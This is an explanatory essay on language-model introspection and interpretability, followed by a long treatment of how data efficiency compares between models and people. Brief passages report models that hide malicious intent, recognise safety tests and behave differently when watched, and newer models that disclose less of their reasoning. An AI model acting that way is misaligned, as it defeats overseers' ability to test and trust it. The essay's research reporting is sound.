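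A model can also use information without making it available for report. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this to the way people's brains adjust their posture while they read, without their noticing. The researchers gave the model a passage in which the next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, it supplied one, but "adjective" never appeared in the lens. When they asked which part of speech came next, "adjective" appeared while the model was still reading the same passage. So asking a model why it gave an answer may bring up concepts that weren't available for report when it answered, and may miss others that shaped the answer.

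The J-lens finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and its results for roughly the first third of a model's layers are mostly uninterpretable. *J-Space* (2026), an outside commentary, also points out several earlier claims to have read a model's mind. But unlike an attribution graph, the lens gives a short list of words that a person can read at a glance.

### Do better models know themselves better?

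There is only limited evidence that self-knowledge comes with general capability, so developers may not be able to get it just by waiting. In Lindsey's comparison of nine Claude models, the newest and most capable, Opus 4 and 4.1, were the best at detecting injected concepts. Among the other seven, capability had little to do with performance, and the comparison included no models released after 2025. Using the J-lens, Anthropic found that larger models were generally better at holding a concept in mind when told to, but this shows control over an internal state rather than an ability to report one accurately.

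Training after pre-training seems to matter at least as much. Gemma's pre-trained version reported an injection about as often when there wasn't one as when there was. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traced the change in OLMo 3.1, a model whose developers publish versions from each stage of training. Fine-tuning on good answers didn't help. The ability to detect injections appeared when the model learned to prefer the better of two answers. In the researchers' own version of this training, the model reported an injection 14 percentage points more often when there was one than when there wasn't. The pairs of answers didn't have to be about introspection, and any of the subjects in the data produced the effect to some extent.

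Nobody had set out to teach OLMo to detect changes in its activations, so developers may improve or damage this kind of ability by accident. Improving it can also take little training. In Gemma, researchers trained a single additional vector and left the rest of the model unchanged, and detection of concepts that weren't in the training rose by 75 percentage points without more false alarms. Progress therefore doesn't seem to require a much more capable model, but it does require developers to measure self-reports and train for accuracy. Hint tests support this, since some newer models disclose less than older ones.

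### Anthropic's aim for 2027

In April 2025 Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He imagined something like a medical scan that would reveal whether a model tended to lie, seek power or give in to attempts to bypass its safeguards. His personal forecast was more cautious. He would "bet strongly" on a sophisticated and reliable scan within 5–10 years, between 2030 and 2035.

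Researchers had made some progress towards this when he wrote. Anthropic had one team put a fault into a model, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole, and asked other teams to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Since then, the J-lens has shown the words "secretly" and "trick" in a model trained to write malicious code. In some safety tests it showed "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model had recognised the test. Suppressing those concepts could bring out bad behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown.

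These are useful discoveries, but they fall well short of reliably detecting most problems. To show reliable detection, researchers would have to test the scan on many models with different faults and some with none, then report how many faults it found and how often it raised a false alarm. Finding signs of bad intentions in models trained to have them is a much easier test. Anthropic seems unlikely to meet its goal on time unless it counts a much narrower set of problems.

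Other researchers have lowered their ambitions. In March 2025, shortly before Amodei's essay, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that feature dictionaries did worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful requests, and it made work on them a lower priority. Later that year the team shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to narrower problems where it could measure progress. Some researchers who once expected interpretability to provide highly reliable safeguards now see it as one imperfect check among several.

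That is a sensible way to use it, as long as the checks don't all fail in the same cases. If two checks each miss a fifth of problems independently, together they miss only one in twenty-five. But a model's written reasoning, its answers about itself and the J-lens all depend on concepts that the model can put into words. All three could miss an influence that the model can't put into words. A feature dictionary might find it if it were among the features researchers had identified. The test of changing one detail in a loan application might also find it, and that test works even if researchers haven't identified anything inside the model.

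## How much more data do models need than people?

By the age of 20, even a keen reader has encountered only a few hundred million words. A leading language model trains on tens of thousands of times as many, and making models larger would barely reduce that ratio. But the comparison isn't equal, because a model learns far more subjects than any one person does, and people are born with brains shaped by evolution. When people and already trained models learn the same few new facts, the difference in speed is much smaller, though people can do more with what they have learned.

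### Counting the words

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. At 16 waking hours a day, that is about 210 million words in 18 years, close to the total of 200 million he gives. He puts the training data of leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Many companies keep their numbers secret, but the lower end is plausible, since Alibaba trained its open-weight model Qwen 3 on about 36 trillion tokens in 2025.

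In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, the psychologist Michael Frank (2023) estimates that a child hears up to about a million words a month in a talkative home and about a tenth of that in a quiet one. He estimates that someone who reads two or three books a week adds roughly 10 million words a year. The table divides 10 trillion and 100 trillion tokens by these estimates.

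| Person | Words so far | Ratio to 10 trillion tokens | Ratio to 100 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old in a quiet home (Frank) | 6 million | 1.7 million | 17 million |
| Five-year-old in a talkative home (Frank) | 60 million | 170,000 | 1.7 million |
| Young adult (Patel) | 200 million | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Keen reader aged 20 (Frank) | 400 million | 25,000 | 250,000 |

Converting words to tokens would hardly matter on this scale. Patel calls the gap "close to a million fold", which fits only the top of his range, and the bottom is 50,000-fold.

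Frank himself reported a smaller gap, with models receiving 10,000 to 100,000 times as much language as children and at least a thousand times as much as the most literate adults. His figures are lower because he used the models of the time. GPT-3 had trained on half a trillion tokens and Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model from 2022, on about a trillion. According to Lancaster University's *Why toddlers are better than AI at learning language*, a person learning at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. At 2,000 words an hour, that would supply about 1.1 trillion words, so this comparison is also out of date. At the same pace, ten trillion words would take more than 850,000 years.

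The ratio has grown because developers have added data to improve the results, so it doesn't show that models have become worse at learning. Today's models can do far more than GPT-3 could. They also learn dozens of languages, along with law, chemistry and programming, which no one person does. A model that needed only the knowledge of an ordinary 20-year-old could presumably manage with less text, but nobody knows how much less.

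### Learning to drive

Patel's other main example is driving. A teenager can learn with about 20 hours of practice. Patel argues that even if the teenager's 16 years of experience of the physical world count as training, the self-driving companies Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data.

This is only partly right. Waymo's driverless cars have covered roughly 200 million miles on public roads, which at 25 miles an hour would take 8 million hours, or 400,000 times the teenager's practice. But 16 years contain about 90,000 waking hours, and counting those too lowers the ratio to about 90. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its driver-assistance software on, which at the same speed would take 400 million hours, or about 4,400 times the teenager's waking hours. So Patel's range fits Tesla but not Waymo's road miles, although Waymo also trains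 on billions of simulated miles.

None of these mileages measures how much data a car needs to learn to drive. A fleet keeps adding miles after its software can already drive, and engineers don't train on every quiet stretch of motorway. The companies also have to do better than a teenager who has just passed a test, since new drivers crash much more often than experienced ones. The network also has to run on a computer inside the car, which limits its size.

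Still, life experience can't be the whole explanation. If it were, a company could train a general-purpose model on years of video and games, give it 20 hours in a car, and have a competent driver. No company has shown that it can do this, though it would be much cheaper than running a fleet for a decade.

### Would a larger model need less data?

Larger models generally learn more from each token. Patel compares the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, with about 5 trillion parameters in a leading model. If a synapse is equivalent to a parameter, which it may not be, then models may be inefficient because they are still too small.

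A scaling law gives an estimate of how much size could help. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced Chinchilla, and fitted this formula to their results:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*L* is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because people's writing is partly unpredictable. The size term, *A*/*N*^α, is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the data term, *B*/*D*^β, is the extra loss from its limited training. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimated.

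Suppose a developer has split a fixed amount of computation optimally between model size and training data. How much less data would an infinitely large model need to reach the same loss?

1. The computation needed for training is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, so with a fixed budget, a model that is 1% larger has to train on about 1% less data.
2. That change lowers the size term by about α% and raises the data term by about β%. At the best division, the gain and the loss cancel out, so α × (size term) = β × (data term).
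3. The size term is therefore β/α times the data term, and the two together equal (1 + β/α) times the data term.
4. An infinitely large model has no size term. Its data term can grow by a factor of 1 + β/α before its loss is as high as the original model's.
5. Because the data term is proportional to 1/*D*^β, the amount of data can shrink by a factor of (1 + β/α)^(1/β).

With the published values, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, this is 1.82^3.57, or about 8.5, so an infinitely large model would need about an eighth of the data. The result doesn't depend on the original model's size, because *N* and *D* have dropped out.

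The factor also changes little with better constants. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results from the colours and positions of dots in a published chart. They found that the original estimates fitted the data badly, partly because the fitting program stopped too early and partly because of rounding. Their values reduce the factor to 7.1.

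A newer formula gives much the same answer. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula makes its largest errors when a model is very large or very small for its data. Their version raises the sum of the size and data terms to a power, so that each affects how much the other matters. Two models with the same loss still have the same sum, and the best division of computation between size and data follows the same rule, so the factor is again (1 + β/α)^(1/β).

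| Source of the constants | α | β | Reduction in data with infinite size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1 times |
| Videau and colleagues, using another team's training runs | 0.32 | 0.39 | 7.7 times |
| Videau and colleagues, using their own runs | 0.73 | 0.63 | 2.7 times |

A brain-sized model would reduce the data needed by less than an infinitely large one would. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, a model 20 times larger needs about a quarter as much data, which would reduce a 50,000-fold gap to about 12,000-fold.

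The calculation is too pessimistic because it assumes that developers divide their computing budget between model size and data in the best way. Many instead train a smaller model on more data because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* explains, a small model is cheaper to run. Such a model has a larger size term, so it has more to gain from growing. If it has ten times as many tokens per parameter as would be best for its computing budget, the saving from infinite size rises to about 28 times, and with a hundred times as many, to about 160 times. But some of this saving only undoes the developer's choice to make the model cheaper to run, and even 160 is far short of 50,000.

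The formula also has to hold well outside the range in which anyone has tested it. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to models with 70 million to about 16 billion parameters, and warned that there was considerable uncertainty in extending their results by many orders of magnitude. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) supports their advice on how to divide computation, but that is a more modest use of the formula than predicting the loss of a huge model trained on little data. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions became worse the further they went beyond the computation used in the runs it was fitted to.

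The formula has already failed for some models with little data for their size, and the brain falls in that range. A person with 100 trillion synapses and 200 million words has about 0.000002 words per synapse. Besiroglu and colleagues had to leave out five models trained on fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter because their losses were unexpectedly high, and they couldn't explain why. If very large models with little data usually do worse than predicted, size will help even less than the calculation suggests.

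The most important assumption is that the training method stays the same. A better method would change the constants, and researchers have already measured some gains of this kind. Patel concludes that people are "on a different scaling curve altogether". That seems right for learning from text, and it means developers can't close the gap just by adding parameters. The conclusion doesn't settle how hard it would be to find a better method.

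Loss is also an imperfect way to compare models with people, because language models are much better than people at guessing the next token of an ordinary web page, and people become competent speakers without learning to do this well. Models may therefore use part of their training data to learn a skill that people don't need.

### What evolution supplies

A newborn child may not be starting from scratch, because evolution shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years, whereas a language model starts with random parameters. On this view, pre-training corresponds to both evolution and childhood, so a fair count of the human data would include all our ancestors' experience.

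Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold a trained network. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, whereas a leading model takes up terabytes. His figure for the genome is too high, since about 3 billion letters at two bits each come to about 750 megabytes. He thinks evolution is more likely to have found good settings and goals for the learning process, and that the brain's connections still have to form during a person's life.

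This is a good argument against inherited knowledge stored as billions of parameters, but a weaker one against inherited assumptions, which can take up very little space and greatly reduce the experience a learner needs. Frank mentions the theory that infants start with core knowledge of objects, agents and events. Chollet relied on the same idea when he designed the ARC puzzles.

*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) tested how much such assumptions could help by building them into EMPA, a program that learns simple video games. EMPA assumes that a game contains several kinds of object, that some kinds move by themselves or chase others, that events happen when objects touch, and that the game ends when one kind runs out. It looks for the set of rules that best explains what it has seen. If it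 has never seen two kinds of object touch, it plans how to bring them together to find out what happens. To win, it tries moves in its own simulation of the game before making them.

The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games. Every object appeared as a plain coloured block, so nobody could recognise a key or a monster by its shape, and the players had to discover the rules for themselves. The researchers measured efficiency as the share of a game's levels a player completed, multiplied by the number of levels completed per action. EMPA came within a factor of ten of people's efficiency on 79 of the games and outperformed them on about two-thirds.

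The researchers also tested Double DQN, a well-known reinforcement learning program that starts without these assumptions. It was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 of the games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In one game, the player has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding fast-moving creatures. People and EMPA could finish all the levels within 500 actions. Double DQN took 100,000 actions to win four levels and still hadn't reached the fifth after a million.

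So starting assumptions can produce a gap as large as the one between models and people. But EMPA had a lot of help. It received a list of the objects and their positions instead of finding them in a picture, and its hypotheses were in the description language the designers had used to write the games. That language allows more than 10^37 different games with ten kinds of object, so EMPA still had plenty to work out, but the right answer was always among the possibilities it considered. Tsividis and colleagues say it is an open question whether the approach would work as well where the program's assumptions match the world less closely. They also point out that Double DQN was never designed to learn quickly.

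People also become much slower when their assumptions no longer hold. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey and colleagues disguised the objects and surfaces in a platform game. Players took more than 20 minutes to finish this version, compared with under two minutes for the ordinary one.

Patel has another reply, which doesn't depend on the size of the genome. If pre-training only made up for evolution and childhood, a pre-trained model should learn its next skill with as little data and practice as an educated adult, but he says it doesn't. Companies pay hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes for a single skill, such as turning old documents into polished Word files. In reinforcement learning, a model may attempt the same task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. This is better evidence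 than the total word count because it compares learners who already have an education. But a company that wants a skill to work for every customer may buy more examples than the model needs to become as good as a trainee, so these numbers don't measure the minimum needed to reach that level.

### Sights, sounds and memories

Children also learn from what they see, hear and touch. Patel accepts that counting this sensory information would raise a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. If people take in 10 billion to 100 billion tokens and models train on 10 trillion to 100 trillion, models use 100 to 10,000 times as much data.

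He doubts that the extra data makes people intelligent, because people who are blind or deaf have the same general intelligence as everyone else. Vision provides by far the largest share of sensory data, so if quantity mattered much, people blind from birth would be at a severe disadvantage in reasoning. Deaf people who communicate by signing and reading may take in far fewer than 200 million words. Many models now also train on pictures and sound, and a fair count would have to include those in the models' total.

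This reply doesn't rule out that the connection between words and the world matters more than the amount of data. A blind child still holds a cup while someone talks about it. Lancaster University describes research arguing that children learn quickly because they actively explore objects, point at what interests them and get responses from other people, while several senses give them matching clues at once. Frank adds that adults often simplify their speech for children. A word heard just when a child is wondering what to call something teaches more than the same word on a random web page. This explains why people need fewer words, but it doesn't show that they need more data than the word count suggests.

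Memory also complicates the comparison. The brain replays past experiences during rest and sleep, so a person may learn many times from one event. If the brain replayed every word a person heard 100 times, the total would be 20 billion words, still 500 times less than 10 trillion.

Models can go over their data again too. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to four passes over the same text were almost as useful as new text. Most developers have had little reason to do this while new text was plentiful, so the size of their training sets partly reflects how much text was available rather than how much was necessary. Replay may be an important part of how people learn from so little, but it reduces the need for new data by spending more computation on the same data.

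### Teaching people and models the same facts

The comparison between models and people changes if it leaves out pre-training data. We don't usually count an adult's decades of experience as part of learning a new board game, so perhaps pre-training shouldn't count when a model learns something in context. By that standard, some models already do well. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, needed fewer actions than the human baseline on most levels of ARC-AGI-3.

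Few studies have given people and models the same new material. Han and McClelland did so in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't* (2025), using an imaginary ranking of five chess players: Lincoln, Roosevelt, Kennedy, Einstein and Elvis Presley. The order varied between participants. Learners judged whether statements about neighbours in the ranking, such as that Lincoln was better than Einstein, were true or false, and found out after each answer whether they were right. People went through the eight statements 20 times, with sums in between to distract them.

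The test then covered every pair in both directions. Someone who had learned that Lincoln was better than Einstein might have to judge whether Einstein was worse than Lincoln. They might also have to combine several facts to compare players who had never appeared together.

Han and McClelland recruited 72 people and used three open-weight models with about 70 billion parameters each. They fine-tuned the models on the statements in one experiment and put the statements in the context window instead in another. The table shows accuracy separately for rankings that put Einstein above Presley, as most people would expect, and for rankings with the reverse order.

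| Learner | Repetitions to pass 90% on the statements | Test accuracy, Einstein higher | Test accuracy, Presley higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10 | 90.4% | 85.8% |
| Fine-tuned models | 35 | 78.5% | 72.8% |

In this experiment, the fine-tuned models needed 3.5 times as many repetitions as people, far less than the 50,000-fold gap in total training data. Their main weakness was in using what they had learned. They remembered every statement, which people did not, but did no better than chance when a question reversed the order of the two names.

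With the statements in context, the models learned faster than people and passed 90% within two repetitions. They did better on the test than the fine-tuned models but worse than people. They made more mistakes on indirect comparisons when Presley ranked above Einstein, even when they wrote out their reasoning first.

Many of the people had turned the separate statements into a single ranking without being told to. Those who reported doing this scored about 10 percentage points higher than the others and answered faster. Llama 3.1, one of the models, answered almost perfectly when Han and McClelland gave it the finished ranking. It could reason from a good summary of the facts but hadn't made one itself.

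The experiment probably makes people look somewhat better than they are. Han and McClelland left out 18 of the 72 participants because they hadn't learned the statements well enough, whereas every fine-tuned model had. The figure of 35 repetitions also depends on the training settings, and the researchers tried only eight combinations of these. The models date from 2024, before developers began training most leading models to reason at length. A newer model might well write out the ranking without help. Researchers could also have a model work out the consequences of each statement, then fine-tune on those consequences. Neither would necessarily make ordinary fine-tuning work better.

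In-context learning looks like the closest match to human learning here, but the models had all 50 learning items, including repetitions, in the prompt for every question. The people did 20 sums between learning and testing and then had to answer from memory, and most still knew the ranking.

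## How fast is data efficiency improving?

Researchers can now match the performance of a simple training method with about a thirteenth of the data, by repeating the same text and combining many models. Most of that gain dates from 2025 and 2026. But a leading model still trains on at least 50,000 times as much text as a person takes in, and nobody has shown that the new methods would work on a model of that size.

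### Data efficiency and compute efficiency

Estimates of how much more efficient training algorithms become each year usually measure compute efficiency, which is how little computation a model needs to reach a given level of performance. An improvement in compute efficiency may not reduce the amount of data the model needs.

Suppose training a model takes one pass through 100 million tokens, and each million tokens takes one unit of computation, for a total of 100 units. One engineer finds a design that needs only a quarter of the computation per token, so training takes 25 units but still uses 100 million tokens. Another engineer trains five models, each making ten passes through the same 40 million tokens, and their averaged predictions are as good as the original model's. That takes 40 × 10 × 5 = 2,000 units. The second engineer's method uses 60% less data than the original but 20 times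 as much computation, so it would appear as a decline in an estimate of compute efficiency.

The two kinds of efficiency overlap, because using less data is one way to train faster. Q Labs accepts in *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) that contests to train a model quickly have produced some savings in data. But a time limit rules out any method that learns more by taking longer. For example, entrants in the contest described in OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* had ten minutes to train on eight chips, so the second engineer's five models would probably have lost.

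### Training on as many words as a child hears

Since 2023, the annual BabyLM challenge has invited researchers to train language models on roughly as much language as a child hears. In *Call for Papers*, Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues (2023) limited one track to 10 million words and another to 100 million. Frank estimates that a child in a talkative home hears 10 million words in about ten months and 100 million in a little over eight years.

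Masked language models have done especially well. An ordinary language model predicts each word from the words before it, so a second pass through a sentence repeats the same prediction tasks. A masked model predicts hidden words from the text on both sides, and each pass can hide different words, so one sentence provides many different tasks.

The 2023 BabyLM winners used a masked design called LTG-BERT and, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), outperformed models trained on trillions of words on the challenge's tests. In 2024 GPT-BERT, which combines masked and ordinary next-word prediction, won both tracks. *BabyLM's First Constructions* (2025) counts 50 entries in those tracks that year. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reported that entries that used more computation tended to do better. The standard tracks now allow at most ten passes through the data,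 though *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that they still don't limit computation.

In their report on the third round, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) found that changes to a model's design or training objective worked best. Many teams instead tried presenting the text in a helpful order, as a teacher might, but had less success. One winner was a diffusion language model, which learns by restoring damaged text. Such models are markedly less prone to memorising repeated text than ordinary ones, according to *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026).

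The winners' scores are less impressive than the comparison with much larger models suggests. BLiMP, one of the main tests, checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in pairs such as "the keys are here" and "the keys is here". Guessing scores 50%, and individual people agree with the test's answers about 89% of the time. In Edman and Fraser's *Mask and You Shall Receive* (2025), the model that won the 10-million-word track for language tasks scored 71.4% on BLiMP, one point above the organisers' baseline. On EWoK, a test of basic knowledge about the world, it scored 51.0%, hardly better than chance.

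Children also learn by talking to people, but that advantage has proved difficult to reproduce in models. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) describes models trained on dialogue and then rewarded for suitable replies. Their best BLiMP score was 56%, compared with 72% for a baseline, though they tracked objects in a story better than the baseline did.

BabyLM can't provide a reliable yearly rate of improvement, partly because its tests and rules keep changing. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) describes a multilingual track added in the 2026 round. The scoring is also questionable, since Edman and Fraser found that a model whose training had accidentally gone wrong got a higher combined score than any model they had introduced. A separate Chinese competition attracted 18 teams, and *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) reports that all three track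 winners were encoder-only models, the type that masked training usually produces.

### Fixed data and unlimited computation

Developers have been increasing pre-training computation about fourfold a year, while the supply of web text grows by about 3%. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, therefore asked how good a model could become if it were trained on a fixed 200 million tokens with unlimited computation.

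A model learns only part of what it can from a sentence the first time, so the obvious way to get more out of the same text is to repeat it. But well beyond about four passes, the model starts to memorise sentences, and its predictions about other text get worse. Larger models memorise more easily. With the usual settings, Kim and colleagues' model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

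Regularisation discourages memorising. Its most important form here was weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. A parameter then stays large only if the text keeps reinforcing it, as happens with a pattern found in thousands of sentences but not with a quirk of one. Kim and colleagues' largest models needed about 30 times the usual weight decay, and with it, larger models were consistently better.

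The researchers also trained several models separately, from different random starting points, and averaged their predictions, which cancels out some of the mistakes. The models may also learn different things from the same text. If a review calls a film "tedious" and gives it one star, either clue is enough to show that the reviewer disliked it. A single model may rely on one clue and neglect the other, but a group is more likely to learn both.

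| Method | Data saving of the best models trained | Estimated limit with infinite computation |
|---|---|---|
| Strong regularisation | 2.09 times | 2.29 times |
| Regularisation and averaging | 3.75 times | 5.17 times |

To calculate these savings, Kim and colleagues fitted a curve showing how the loss falls as the standard method gets more data, then found how much data that method would need to match the new one. The curve has the form *L* = *E* + *A*/*D*^α, as in the Chinchilla formula but without the term for size. The standard method's best loss on 200 million tokens was 3.75, and the estimated limit for averaging was 3.17. With *E* at about 1.93 and α at about 0.235, the saving is

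((3.75 − 1.93) / (3.17 − 1.93))^(1/0.235) ≈ 5.1

A modest fall in loss is worth a lot of data because adding data lowers the loss so slowly.

Running a group of models takes a lot of compute, but a single model can learn to imitate the group. When Kim and colleagues trained one small model on text generated by a group of eight, it kept 83% of the group's advantage.

In February 2026 Q Labs, which works on data efficiency, started an open contest called NanoGPT Slowrun. Entrants try to get the lowest loss from 100 million tokens of web text, with almost no limit on computation in the main track. The first entry, a large model with heavy regularisation, had a loss of 3.402. Averaging eight such models brought the loss down to 3.264 the next day. By 23 April the record was 3.001, from a run that used about 350 times as much computing time as the first entry.

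One important step was to train each new model partly on the previous model's predictions. Suppose the data contains the sentence "She poured the tea into a cup". The text shows only that "cup" came after "a", but an earlier model might give "cup" a probability of 60%, "mug" 25% and "Tuesday" almost nothing. The new model can then learn from this one sentence that "mug" would also have made sense.

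In *q0*, a paper mainly from Q Labs, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) took this further. They saved a version of the model every two passes, then made the training adjustments larger for a while so that the next version would differ from the last. Two training runs produced 128 models this way, each learning partly from the one before. The researchers separately calculated how much weight to give each model in the final prediction. The largest run reached a loss of 2.987. They estimate that a simple baseline called Nanochat would need 12.9 times as much data to match it.

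Some of *q0*'s gains are in computation. With the same text, the method needed only about 56 passes to match an ordinary group of eight models that had used 256 in total. When both used 256 passes, the data saving rose from about 10 times to about 12 times. The figure of 12.9 is also not directly comparable with Kim and colleagues' 5.17, because Kim and colleagues compared their methods with a standard one that they had already tuned to repeat its data.

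Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, found that training repeatedly on the same text works better when the model adjusts its parameters after smaller batches, probably because the adjustments are noisier and make memorising harder. Rearranging the documents into new sequences on each pass also helped. With these and other changes, a model with 1.5 billion parameters benefited from 32 passes through the text instead of 8. This would be difficult to do with a leading model, because smaller batches require many more adjustments, which must be made one after another. Min estimates that training a model with 70 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text this way could take more than 20 years. Larger batches would shorten the training but lose some of the benefit.

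### Learning a video game in two hours

Games provide a clearer comparison with people, because researchers can give a program and a person the same amount of practice. The Atari 100k test allows 100,000 actions in each of 26 old video games, or about two hours of play. The usual score is

(program's score − random score) / (person's score − random score)

If random play earns 200 points, a person earns 1,200 and the program 700, the program gets 50%.

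DQN, the program that made Atari games a standard test in 2015, practised for 200 million frames of each game, more than a month of continuous play. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) introduced EfficientZero, which did about as well with one five-hundredth of the experience. EfficientZero's average score was 194% of the human level and its median 109%, so a few very high scores raised the average.

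EfficientZero saves experience by learning to predict the game and then practising in its predictions:

1. It turns the screen into a short list of numbers describing the situation.
2. It learns to predict how each action will change those numbers and how many points it will earn.
3. Before moving, it tries out many sequences of actions in this learned model and prefers those that lead to good results.
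4. It trains itself to choose such actions more quickly next time.

Once the model has learned to predict that the player dies after touching a skull, the program can reject thousands of imagined routes through the skull without losing another life. EfficientZero also compares its prediction of the next situation with what appears on the screen, so it can learn from every action, even in games where points are rare.

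A program can also reach this level without planning ahead. BBF, described in *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023), has a larger network and reuses its stored experience many times, and it matched people within 100,000 actions. The 29 Atari games outside the test were significantly harder for BBF, but the difference was even larger for DQN, so the researchers saw no evidence that BBF suited only the chosen games.

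These programs learn remarkably fast, given that they start without any knowledge of objects or video games. But matching people's scores after two hours doesn't mean that they learn as quickly as people throughout those two hours. In one of the games that Tsividis and colleagues used, people finished every level within 500 actions. Atari games also let a program restart any number of times and show it the score, advantages that a person learning a job would seldom have.

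### Small models and a thousand puzzles

Some very small networks have learned to solve difficult puzzles without any pre-training. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, with 27 million parameters, solved 40.3% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 after training on about 1,000 examples. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) simplified it into the Tiny Recursive Model, which has only 7 million parameters and solved 45%. That was more than several large language models of the time solved, including DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the same design solved only 8% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2.

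The Tiny Recursive Model starts with a rough answer and a set of working notes, both stored as numbers. It updates the notes several times, uses them to revise the answer, and repeats this process up to 16 times. Because the same small network does every step, the model can carry out a long calculation with few parameters, which leaves it less room to memorise the examples. An earlier model used two networks, according to *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026). The second was probably unnecessary, since analyses cited in *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) suggest that most of the earlier model's gains came from repetition, not from the division into two levels.

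The models are less data-efficient than the figure of 1,000 examples suggests. Their designers also train them on many altered copies of each puzzle, with different colours or a different orientation. This requires no new data, but it depends on a person knowing that colour and orientation don't affect the rule. The training also includes the worked examples from the test puzzles, each with a label identifying its puzzle. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that the Tiny Recursive Model solved nothing when given a blank or incorrect label. Averaging over 1,000 altered versions of each test puzzle also added about 11 percentage points to its score.

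So the model learns each test puzzle partly during training, and it would need more training to attempt a new one. Still, it shows that a suitable design can replace a lot of data when the task is narrow. The model has no knowledge of language or anything else outside its puzzles, so we can't infer from its success how much text a general-purpose model needs.

### DARPA's Learning with Less Labels

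Most organisations adapt an existing model instead of training one from scratch, so they mainly need labelled examples of their own task. DARPA's practical complaint in 2018 was the cost of labelling.

DARPA (2018) announced a programme called Learning with Less Labels two months before AI Next. It aimed to cut the data needed to build a model by a factor of a million, and the data needed to adapt one from millions of labelled examples to hundreds. If a room's acoustics changed, for instance, engineers might have to retrain a speech recogniser on a new set of recordings. DARPA's *Learning with Less Labeling* later stated the million-fold target in terms of labelled data, which, taken literally, means that a task that had required a million labelled pictures would require one.

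The programme was to last three years, according to Military Aerospace's *Efficient artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning models are focus of DARPA* (2018). DOT&E's *LwLL* (2023), a March 2023 synopsis from the Pentagon's testing office, still gave the same targets and reported no results. Searches found no published figures for the whole programme, so it isn't possible to say how close it came to them.

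General-purpose models have since achieved much of what DARPA wanted for tasks that involve ordinary text. GPT-4 did well on WinoGrande with only five examples in its prompt, whereas RoBERTa had trained on thousands. This reduces the number of labeled examples needed, but the pre-training that makes it possible uses far more data than the systems DARPA criticized. A company that adapts someone else's model still needs less data of its own, because it doesn't have to collect the pre-training data.

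A few examples are less certain to be enough when the task is unlike anything in pre-training, such as reading an unusual military sensor. Users also need labelled examples to check the system, even if it learned from only ten. To be 95% confident that it's wrong less than 1% of the time, they would have to test it on about 300 labelled cases without finding an error.

Better training can also reduce the data needed for larger changes. Kim and colleagues gave Llama 3.2, an open-weight model with 3 billion parameters, further training on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. They used smaller batches, repeated the text and averaged eight models, which together scored 40.6% on three mathematics tests. A single model trained on 73 billion tokens with the usual settings scored 39.2%. They describe this as a 17.5-fold saving in data. Some of the saving probably comes from better settings, because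 they didn't tune the larger run in the same way.

### Synthetic data

If text is scarce, a model can write more of it. Kim and colleagues trained a new model on a mixture of the original text and text written by an earlier model of the same size, and the new model did much better than the earlier one. The improvement is surprising because a model can't put information into its output that it doesn't have. Training repeatedly on nothing but a model's own output, however, can make later models worse.

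This worked because the first model hadn't learned everything it could from the original text. The second model had a different random starting point, so training it on the first model's output had some of the effect of averaging the two. Synthetic data can therefore help a model learn more from the original text, but it can't supply missing facts. If the original text doesn't include the name of the person who runs a particular hospital, the generated text won't either, except by luck.

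An outside check adds information, as when a computer marks a model's answers during reinforcement learning. But the only check on a diplomatic letter or a medical diagnosis may be an expert's judgment or the patient's later condition, and gathering those means collecting real data again.

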